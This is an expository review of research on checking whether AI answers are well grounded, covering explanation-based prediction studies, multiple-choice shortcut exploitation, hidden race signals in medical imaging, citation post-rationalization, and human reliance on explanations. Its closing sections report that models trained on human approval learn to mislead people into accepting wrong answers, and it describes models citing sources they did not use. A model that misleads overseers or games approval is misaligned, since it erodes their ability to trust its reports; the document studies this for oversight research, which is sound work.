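NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so NSG is about 35%. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, but accuracy rose by only 4 to 11 percentage points.

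Any sensible explanation might help, even one from another model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and the other four families also showed small but statistically clear drops. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other models still provided about 88–95% of the benefit, so most of the useful information was not specific to the model that gave the answer.

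The explanations may also have corrected the predictors' tendency to expect the model's answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected a change 17–39% of the time without the explanation and 12–20% with it. The two strongest predictors made this error least often before seeing explanations, and their overall accuracy rose by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. People who rarely make this error might also gain less from explanations.

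NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. For one Gemma model, it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning the explanations made predictions worse.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Someone could accept the stated principle as sufficient reason for the first choice and still predict the second incorrectly.

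Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 6–15% of cases. This rate probably overstates how often explanations cause errors, because all five might also have been wrong without them. Inconsistency in the model's answers accounts for only part of the failures. For one Qwen model, always predicting its most likely answer could have given an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for predictions made with the explanations.

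The benefit may not extend to less structured tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using five predictors ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. This happened because the trained models described in confident detail what would change their behaviour and were often wrong.

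### Predicting without the explanation

In most of these results, the predictors are language models that were trained on much of the same material as the models they predict. In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues showed in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that such predictors can do well from the input alone. They used language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with explanations given as highlighted words, written reasons or descriptions of the concepts a classifier uses.

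The classifier got half of the test examples wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. But on several datasets, a predictor that saw only the text, a description of the task and the names of the categories scored above 70%. To reach 70%, a predictor must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it predicts all of the correct outputs. Hase and Bansal's precaution of balancing right and wrong outputs therefore doesn't stop a predictor from succeeding by making the same mistakes as the model.

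Adding explanations changed few predictions. For a classifier that sorted short biographies by profession, one method described the concept of "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another method listed academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against "dentist". The predictor's average score was 71.2% with either method. The explanations helped more when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

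Researchers can hide the category names behind labels such as "Class 1" so that the predictor has to learn what each label means, but an explanation can then score well just by giving those meanings. Poché and colleagues tested explanations that only named the category, and these outperformed every other concept method.

Explicit instructions to the predictor may not solve the problem either. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells the predictor that the model makes mistakes and that predicting the correct answer will not work. But in Poché and colleagues' experiments, explicitly telling the predictor to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

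Poché and colleagues' findings limit what any study of this kind can show about people. A high score may come from knowledge that the predictor shares with the model, and a small gain may mean that the predictor didn't use a helpful explanation. Researchers who want to replace people with a language model should first test both on the same items and check that explanations change their predictions in similar ways. The findings don't refute Mayne and colleagues' positive case, because they subtracted the accuracy that predictors reached without explanations. Poché and colleagues also used fairly small predictors, with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, on familiar tasks.

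### What prediction adds to the check

People can also follow a model's reasoning but misjudge which steps depend on which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people two models' reasoning on simple mathematics problems. Participants chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

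In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader would naturally pick the one that gives the distance. Without it, the model began a different sentence about what it should find first. The test measures influence on the next sentence, not the final answer, so the model might have reached the same total either way. It still shows that people's sense of how the sentences in a text connect is a poor guide to how the model uses them.

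An overseer could add a prediction test once people have accepted an evidence subset as sufficient:

1. Prepare changed versions of the input. Some should keep the accepted evidence and alter the rest, and others should do the reverse.
2. Ask people to predict the model's answer to each version. One group should see the accepted evidence first, and a similar group should not.
3. Run the model on the same versions and compare its answers with the predictions.

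Suppose the skin-cancer classifier calls a photograph malignant, and either the lesion or the ruler beside it would be enough to produce that answer. A dermatologist who sees only the lesion agrees that it is melanoma, so the original check passes the answer. The overseer then replaces the lesion with a harmless mole and leaves the ruler in place. The dermatologist judged the evidence correctly but wrongly predicts that the classifier will now answer "benign". It still answers "malignant" because the ruler alone is enough.

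The test's result depends on which changes the overseer tries. If none of the harmless moles has a ruler beside it, the dermatologist's predictions could all be correct while the shortcut stays hidden. Good predictions also can't show that the classifier's grounds are legitimate. Once dermatologists learn that the classifier relies on the ruler, they could predict its answers very well and would have less reason to trust them.

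## When is a flagged answer well founded after all?

A flagged answer may still be well founded if the model has information that people lack, makes a sound inference they missed or detects something they can't see. The flag may also concern a fragment of the input that the model didn't rely on when it had the whole input. An overseer can often tell these cases apart with further experiments.

### Knowledge that people lack or have to ignore

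A short extract can be enough for anyone who already knows the missing facts. One model, shown only the four possible answers to a school science question, picked out "need energy to survive" because it is true of all living things. A biologist might do the same, while someone who had forgotten their biology would call the evidence insufficient. People may also call it insufficient when they know the fact but have to ignore it, as the annotators of SufficientFacts did.

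Whether remembered knowledge is a legitimate ground for an answer depends on the question. A remembered release date is a good ground for saying when a film came out. But knowing that most contracts allow early termination is a poor substitute for reading the clause when someone asks about a particular contract. A remembered answer key is a poor ground for either kind of question, because it helps only with questions the model has already seen.

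### Sound inference from what seems too little

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, including ARC (school science) and MMLU (mostly college subjects). All twelve scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would give 25%.

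The table shows six of the models reasoning before they answer. It also shows their accuracy when the researchers added "I don't know" as an option.

| Model | ARC | ARC, with "I don't know" | MMLU | MMLU, with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 50.8% | 45.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 52.9% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.8% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 46.6% | 44.4% | 43.5% |
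| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 44.4% | 45.3% | 38.9% | 40.8% |
| Command R | 44.4% | 45.0% | 40.4% | 38.4% |

Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 model-benchmark pairs when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't.

To find out how the models did it, one researcher took 180 pieces of reasoning that three of the models had written for ARC questions and sorted them by strategy. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of them, with 93% agreement.

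| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact about an option | All living things need energy |
| Ruling out a false option | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Noticing a pattern among the options | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the missing question and answering it | The question is probably about getting reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

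The models sometimes used shallow cues, but they used the other four strategies more often. Balepur and colleagues consider those four less problematic because they require skills the test was meant to measure, or harder ones. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model reasoned that the question was probably about renewable resources and chose trees. When models guessed the question, their guess had the same meaning as the real one for 83% of correct answers on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% of wrong answers. Some of the questions may have been in the training data, though no guess matched the original word for word.

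The written reasoning may not show what produced the answers, so Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence. It passed three checks. In one, GPT-5 identified the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, but this check is weak because the reasoning usually leads up to the answer.

Calling these strategies less problematic also seems a little generous. A model that chooses trees because the other three options are non-renewable needs some knowledge of resources, but it also relies on how examiners write questions. Outside an exam, nobody supplies three wrong answers to compare. If the overseer wants to know whether the model can reason about resources, flagging such an answer is a false alarm. The flag is justified if the overseer wants to know whether the model could have answered without seeing the options.

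### A signal that people cannot see

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example of a signal hidden from people. The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals whose images they had not trained on. The researchers stated that experts can't do this but didn't test any experts.

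*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well radiologists and a classifier could identify patients' race from the same 480 X-rays. The three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, were barely better than chance. The classifier, a simple one that used the internal activity of a diagnostic model, reached an AUROC of 0.78 for Black patients.

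The check would have flagged many of the networks' answers about race. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. These flags would mostly be false alarms, because the signal was real and held up across hospitals. The radiologists' judgment that the evidence was insufficient is also weak evidence against the answers here, because they couldn't identify race from the whole image either.

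Gichoya and colleagues could not find the source of the signal. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. Later studies found that the way hospitals take and process the images contributes to it. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the signal lies in the number of pixels at each shade of grey, regardless of position. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that these counts were enough to identify race, and that the direction from which the X-ray was taken was another major contributor. *RadDiff*, a 2026 system that describes differences between sets of images, led its developers to conclude that race prediction depends largely on such non-biological factors.

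A signal that is sound evidence of recorded race can still be the wrong basis for a diagnosis. In an invented example, 30% of one group's X-rays at a hospital show fluid around the lungs, compared with 10% of another's. A model that detects the group can improve its accuracy there by answering "fluid" more often for the first group when the lungs look ambiguous. Two patients with identical lungs could then get different diagnoses, and at a hospital where the rates are equal, favouring "fluid" for the first group would only add errors. The training diagnoses may also reflect unequal care. If doctors often missed a disease in one group, a model could learn to miss it too, and a test labelled by the same doctors would count those misses as correct.

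It is less clear how much diagnostic models use race. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models whose internal activity revealed more about patients' demographics also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs. They conclude that models use demographic shortcuts, but note that a model can encode race without using it. In Sutariya and Petersen's experiment, a classifier could predict race from a diagnostic network's internal activity with an AUROC of about 0.64, far below what networks trained to predict race achieve.

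Unequal error rates don't prove that a model uses race as a shortcut either. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models within each of two hospitals. No model differed significantly between race groups in how well it ranked images with a disease above images without it. But the models used the same cut-off for all groups to call an image positive. At that cut-off, 107 of the models at one hospital wrongly called images without the disease positive significantly more often for some groups than for others. The median difference was 12 wrong calls per 100 such images. The same pattern appeared when the classifier used features from a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about race. The classifier was trained, so it could still have picked up a shortcut. The researchers suggest examining the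 cut-off for each group before retraining the model.

### A fragment the model did not rely on

A flag can be false because the search found a fragment that the model didn't base its original answer on. Different searches can find different sufficient sets of pixels in the same picture, and a model may respond erratically to a fragment unlike anything in its training data.

The options-only results show why a model that can answer from a fragment may not rely on that fragment when it has the full question. When Balepur and colleagues also gave the models the questions, the models still recalled facts and ruled out options, but shallow cues usually appeared only after they had solved the problem. One model, for instance, worked out a turtle's speed and then wrote that some of the other speeds offered were implausibly fast.

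Comparing accuracy with and without the question gives a rough idea of how much the question mattered. Scores on ARC and MMLU were much higher with it. But on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did about as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately, so their accuracy with the question could have come from the options. When they reasoned first, having the question helped noticeably more. These results are averages, so an overseer can't use them to determine what the model used for any one answer.

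### Are patterns that mean nothing to people legitimate grounds?

Researchers disagree about patterns that predict the right answer but look like noise to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) consider them genuine features of the data, but Carter and colleagues see relying on them as a fault because they may be missing from images from another source.

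Ilyas and colleagues sought to explain *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered, usually imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. For a task with two categories, let y be +1 or −1 depending on the correct category, and let f(x) be the strength of a feature in image x. The average below is over all images.

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after someone makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image.

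A useful feature that fails the second test is *non-robust*. To find out whether such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Take a picture of, say, a dog and choose another category at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture very slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. It still looks like a dog to people.
3. Label it "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
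4. Train a new network on these pictures, then test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The new network classified ordinary pictures well, although nearly all of its training labels would have looked wrong to a person. It must have learned from the slight alterations, so the non-robust features also predict categories in ordinary pictures. On this view, a sufficiency gap may reveal only a difference between what people and networks detect. Ilyas and colleagues add that explanations designed to look sensible to people hide features that the model uses.

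The experiment is strong evidence that the patterns are predictive. But because the test pictures came from the same collection as the originals, the experiment doesn't show that the patterns would predict anything in pictures from elsewhere, which is Carter and colleagues' concern.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using methods that learn without labels. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. With one of these methods, on a collection of small photographs, robust features gave 79% of the accuracy from the original images, while non-robust features gave 43%, and 31% in the worst case. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of learning. However, they had extracted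 the features from networks trained with labels, which may have favoured learning with labels. A pattern can also be real evidence even if some methods fail to learn it.

Carter and colleagues' own evidence against relying on such patterns is suggestive but incomplete. They trained networks on photographs with a random 20% of the pixels missing, expecting this to disrupt meaningless patterns. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, but accuracy on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones rose by 5.3 to 6.3 points. The networks also needed more pixels to reach a confident answer. These results fit the idea that relying on sparse patterns makes a network fragile, but training with missing pixels could itself have prepared the networks for corrupted photographs.

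The two groups may be describing slightly different patterns. Carter and colleagues found that a network trained to resist adversarial changes still gave confident answers from meaningless scraps of an image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, a 2026 study, distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that exploit blind spots in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had also acknowledged that some adversarial examples don't involve useful features.

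Neither position settles what to do about a particular flag. A pattern that means nothing to people deserves investigation, but if it predicts answers in one collection, that is a reason not to dismiss it. An overseer needs to know whether the pattern would keep predicting answers where the model will be used, and whether it bears on the question people are asking.

### Tests to run after a flag

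| Test | Suggests a false alarm | Suggests bad grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cue but not the correct answer | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
| Change the setting | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| Ask for the missing knowledge | People accept the fragment once they have the fact | The fact is false, or people still reject the fragment |
| Retrain without the cue | The task suffers because the cue carried real evidence | The model does as well or better elsewhere |

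**Changing the cue** is usually the quickest of these tests. Balepur and colleagues examined a question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle. The cue had produced the original answer, at least when the question was missing. An overseer would have to repeat the test with the question included to learn whether the model still relies on the cue. It also helps to keep the options and change the question so that a different option is correct. A model that uses the question should then change its answer.

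For multiple-choice tests, an overseer can also take the options away. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models' accuracy with options, A(options), and without them, A(free). With k options, they measured how much the options helped beyond lucky guessing:

E = (A(options) − 1/k) − A(free) × (k − 1)/k

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right without options and 80% with four options. Guessing at random on the 40% it couldn't answer would raise its score to 70%. E is the remaining 10 points. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do significantly better with them than without them. Replacing one option with "No other option is correct", which was sometimes the right answer, reduced this advantage. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably reduce it.

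**Changing the setting** tests whether a signal still predicts the answer elsewhere. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes networks that predicted age, sex and race from ultrasound videos of the heart. At another institution, the networks still predicted age and sex accurately, but their predictions of race did not carry over well. The researchers concluded that the networks were predicting race through other characteristics that differed between the groups. A signal that does carry over could still be a shortcut if both hospitals share the habit that produces it, such as measuring only worrying moles in dermatology.

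Methods for removing shortcuts from a model need the same test. In the 2024 study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, methods that remove demographic shortcuts closed gaps in error rates between groups at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy. But in five of 16 combinations of disease and demographic group, models that were fairer at the original hospital were less fair elsewhere, and in another three they were only weakly fairer.

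To **ask for the missing knowledge**, the overseer has the model state the fact that links the fragment to its answer, checks that fact independently, and shows people the fragment again with the fact added. If they now judge the evidence sufficient, the original flag probably came from a difference in knowledge. The model could still state a true fact that it hadn't used to reach its answer, so this test can show that good grounds exist but can't show that the model relied on them.

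A network that only classifies images can't state a fact, but researchers can make the signal it uses visible. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes generated X-rays that exaggerate whatever pushes a classifier towards an answer. Experts who compared them noticed, for example, that the collarbones sat lower relative to the lungs as the classifier became more confident that a patient was Black. They could then consider whether this came from anatomy or from how the X-ray was taken. In the images studied, 76% of White patients' X-rays and 69% of Black patients' were taken from front to back, so the classifier could have used at least this difference in how they were taken.

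**Retraining without the cue** is the most demanding test, and its result can be hard to interpret. Sutariya and Petersen trained diagnostic networks on X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs. At a second hospital, the AUROC for predicting race from the networks' internal activity fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUROC for diagnosis hardly changed (0.742 to 0.738). The networks evidently didn't need some of the racial signal. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUROC for race further, to 0.566, but the AUROC for diagnosis also fell, to 0.696. The hidden areas could have held real evidence of disease, or the artificial edges could have interfered with the networks' predictions. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) used a gentler method, altering images during training, which made race harder to detect and the models fairer. After any retraining, the overseer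 still has to test the original model to find out whether the flagged answer depended on the cue.

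## When do people accept evidence that should not convince them?

An answer can wrongly pass the check in two ways. The evidence may look sufficient even though the answer is wrong, or it may support a correct answer that the model reached without using it. Overseers are less likely to discover these misses than false alarms, because nobody investigates an answer that has passed.

### One convincing sentence

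Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built programs that look for convincing evidence for an answer, whether or not it is right. They used multiple-choice questions about passages from RACE and DREAM, two collections of English exams for Chinese students. They gave each program one of the possible answers, and it picked the sentence from the passage that it predicted would most convince a question-answering model, the "judge", of that answer. People then saw the question, the options and only that sentence, and chose an answer.

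The table shows how often people chose the assigned answer, based on 100 questions from each collection.

| Who or what chose the sentence | RACE, right answer assigned | RACE, wrong answer assigned | DREAM, right answer assigned | DREAM, wrong answer assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence shown | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| A program that predicts the judge's response | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |
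| A program that tries every sentence on the judge | 68.4% | 28.4% | 82.5% | 34.6% |
| People | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |

On RACE, a single sentence nearly doubled the share of people who chose the assigned wrong answer, from 15.8% to 31.1%. The sentences were genuine quotations, and sentences that people picked for the same purpose misled readers about as often. This is probably partly because teachers wrote the exams' wrong options to be plausible.

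On RACE, people found the sentences from the exhaustive search slightly less convincing than those from the predicting program, even though trying every sentence should find the one that convinces the judge most. Perez and colleagues suggest that the exhaustive search sometimes picks a sentence that exploits a quirk of the judge. The predicting program is less likely to pick such sentences because quirks are hard to predict. If so, people would reject some of the sentences from the exhaustive search, and the check would catch those, but it would miss more of the sentences from the predicting program.

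People had to choose one of the options, so the 31.1% is not the rate at which they would call a sentence sufficient for a wrong answer. Some would presumably have said the sentence wasn't enough if that had been an option.

### Showing evidence for every answer

Perez and colleagues also showed people the sentences selected for all the possible answers together. On RACE, people read 3.3 sentences on average instead of 18.2. With the best selection methods, they answered 73.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.3% from the full passage and 52.5% with no passage. On DREAM, they read 2.4 sentences instead of 12.2 and answered up to 83.8% correctly, compared with 93.0% from the full passage.

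Someone who sees only the best sentence for one answer can't tell whether the passage contains stronger evidence for another answer. In one DREAM dialogue, two people discuss how machines might come to resemble humans, and the question is what they are talking about. The options are computers in the future, people's imagination and possible changes in the future. For each option, the program found a sentence that made the judge more than 99% confident in that option. Any of these sentences could pass as sufficient evidence on its own, but a reader who sees all three has to compare them. The comparison usually favours the right answer because the passage tends to contain stronger evidence for it.

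The results for two versions of the judge fit this explanation. On DREAM, sentences chosen to convince the smaller version were more persuasive for right answers and less persuasive for wrong answers than sentences chosen to convince the larger one. When people saw the sentences for all the answers, they scored 83.8% with the smaller version's sentences and 75.0% with the larger version's.

Much of the benefit may have come simply from seeing relevant text. When a program picked the sentences most similar to the question, without considering the answers, people scored 69.7% on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM. Several of the programs that looked for evidence for each answer did worse. With only 100 questions in each collection, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

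An overseer could apply the same idea by showing people the best evidence for each rival answer before they judge the model's answer. This is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for open ones, where somebody has to think of the rival answers first. In a debate between models, each model argues for its answer as well as quoting evidence.

### Citations that support an answer but did not produce it

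Systems that answer from retrieved documents often cite them. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved document that happens to support the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. They count a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. People who read the document can judge only whether it supports the statement.

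Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that its developer had trained to give answers with citations:

1. They had the model answer a question from retrieved documents and cite them.
2. They copied a short phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens, and added it to the end of another document.
3. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered document for that statement.

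The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% when the model had cited it for something else, and in 12% when it was chosen at random. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. This overstates the result, because the experiment measured how often the model cites a document after words are added to it, which may differ from how often it adds ordinary citations after the fact.

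In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

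Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements in three collections based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a collection based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia rate as about one cited sentence in seven, which is closer to the 14.0% and 14.8% figures than to the 9.1%.

Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cited the passages without the added words. This comparison matters most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. When they counted any citation of such a passage, the added words appeared to fool the model 79–90% of the time. But the model cited these passages 100% of the time without the added words, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages it had already cited. When they counted only citations for the statement whose words they had copied, the added words raised the citation rate by 11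 to 20 percentage points.

The remaining effect may occur because the model matches words instead of tracking where its answer came from. It may also occur because the model is following its instructions, since the prompt limited it to the passages and the altered passage now contains part of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often each explanation applies. An unchanged citation doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a model could answer from memory and consistently cite the right article.

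In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for what makes it cite a document. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a document that stated the answer or an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. An early influence was whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive influences.

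Van Dort and Heuss restored more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the components they had identified, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. Citing and answering are therefore at least partly separate in this model. There is weaker evidence that the model cites by matching names, because the irrelevant documents differed from the relevant ones in both the name and the supporting fact. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have helped to separate the two.

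In the Ledger example, people would rightly find the original article sufficient, so asking them can't reveal whether the model used it. An overseer could instead change the article to name a different actor and run the model again. Wallat and colleagues reason that a model that had relied on the article should then change its answer or base it on something else. If it still answers "Heath Ledger" and cites the altered article, the citation no longer supports the answer and the model probably answered from memory. If a fact had changed since the model's training, answering this way would produce an outdated answer that cites a current source.

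### Do explanations and sources help people notice errors?

A reader who opened that source could notice the conflict. Whether people do so depends on what else they see and how easily they can reach the evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 308 people. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance. The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's.

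| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When people saw both explanations and sources, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither, so adding an explanation seems to have cancelled most of the effect of sources on wrong answers.

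People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants got right. The sources were also better than many that models provide. The researchers found them all real and relevant, and generally accurate. Even so, people opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained such a contradiction. Kim and colleagues didn't add the contradictions deliberately, so other features of the three questions may have contributed to the lower reliance.

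People may read more of the evidence if it is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a fact-checking system's verdicts on eight claims, each with two evidence documents that they could open without leaving the page. For each claim, people chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used wrong verdicts, but they made people less likely to open every document. About 56% of those who saw explanations did so, compared with 83% of those who didn't.

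People can read evidence and still judge it badly. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability, most often statistics. A document with precise figures could therefore seem trustworthy even to someone who didn't know where the figures came from.

Citations can also reassure people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that the more often people checked citations, the less they trusted the answers, though distrust may have caused the checking. When people checked randomly assigned citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

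Explanations helped much more in one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026). Eighty people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admissions test. They all saw a model's answers, six right and four wrong, and three of the four groups saw something more. *Recovery* means rejecting a wrong answer from the model and choosing the right one.

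| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Even when people saw the model's explanations, they recovered from fewer than half of its errors (47.5%, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answers). Each group had just 20 people, so each recovery rate comes from 80 cases. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error. For both reasons, the gain in recovery is less well established than the gain in accuracy.

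The same researchers found the opposite pattern on visual puzzles. Recovery was lowest with the model's explanations (16.2%) and highest with probabilities (37.5%), though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The puzzle explanations came from an older model, so the type of task may not be the only reason for the difference.

One plausible account of these conflicting results is that explanations help when readers can test them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to find a flaw in an argument about it. Unless an explanation of an obscure fact contradicts itself, most people can't judge it without opening a source. This means people's approval of evidence is a better sign that an AI answer is well grounded when the evidence comes with the means to test it.

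### Why human sufficiency is a poor training target

Developers could try to improve a model by rewarding it whenever people judge its evidence sufficient. The danger is Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once it is the target. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on human approval can make people accept more of its wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 points on programming problems, while the models' accuracy barely changed.

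Human sufficiency would have the same weakness. A model would earn the same reward for evidence that is good and evidence that only looks good, as long as people accept it. When good evidence is hard to find, the model can gain more by choosing evidence that people will accept. Perez and colleagues' programs often found such evidence for wrong answers, even though they had learned only from a model's reactions, not people's.

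In an invented example with 1,000 answers, training changes how often people accept the evidence but not how many answers are well grounded.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Well-grounded answers | 800 | 800 |
| Well-grounded answers that people accept | 720 | 760 |
| Badly grounded answers that people accept | 40 | 140 |
| Share of all answers that people accept | 76% | 90% |
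| Share of accepted answers that are badly grounded | 5% | 16% |

The check used to catch 160 of the 200 badly grounded answers and now catches only 60, but an overseer who tracked only the acceptance rate would think the model had improved.

Checking that the evidence is also enough for the model wouldn't solve this. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, sentences supporting wrong answers often convinced both people and models. It would be safer to use people's sufficiency judgments only for testing, not for training. But if developers train many versions of a model and always release the one whose evidence people accept most often, they are still selecting for evidence that looks good.

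### Remedies that researchers have tested

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers instead of human approval. These models misled people far less often when they were wrong, and their accuracy improved. But this method requires known answers, and an overseer usually needs the check most when the answer is unknown.

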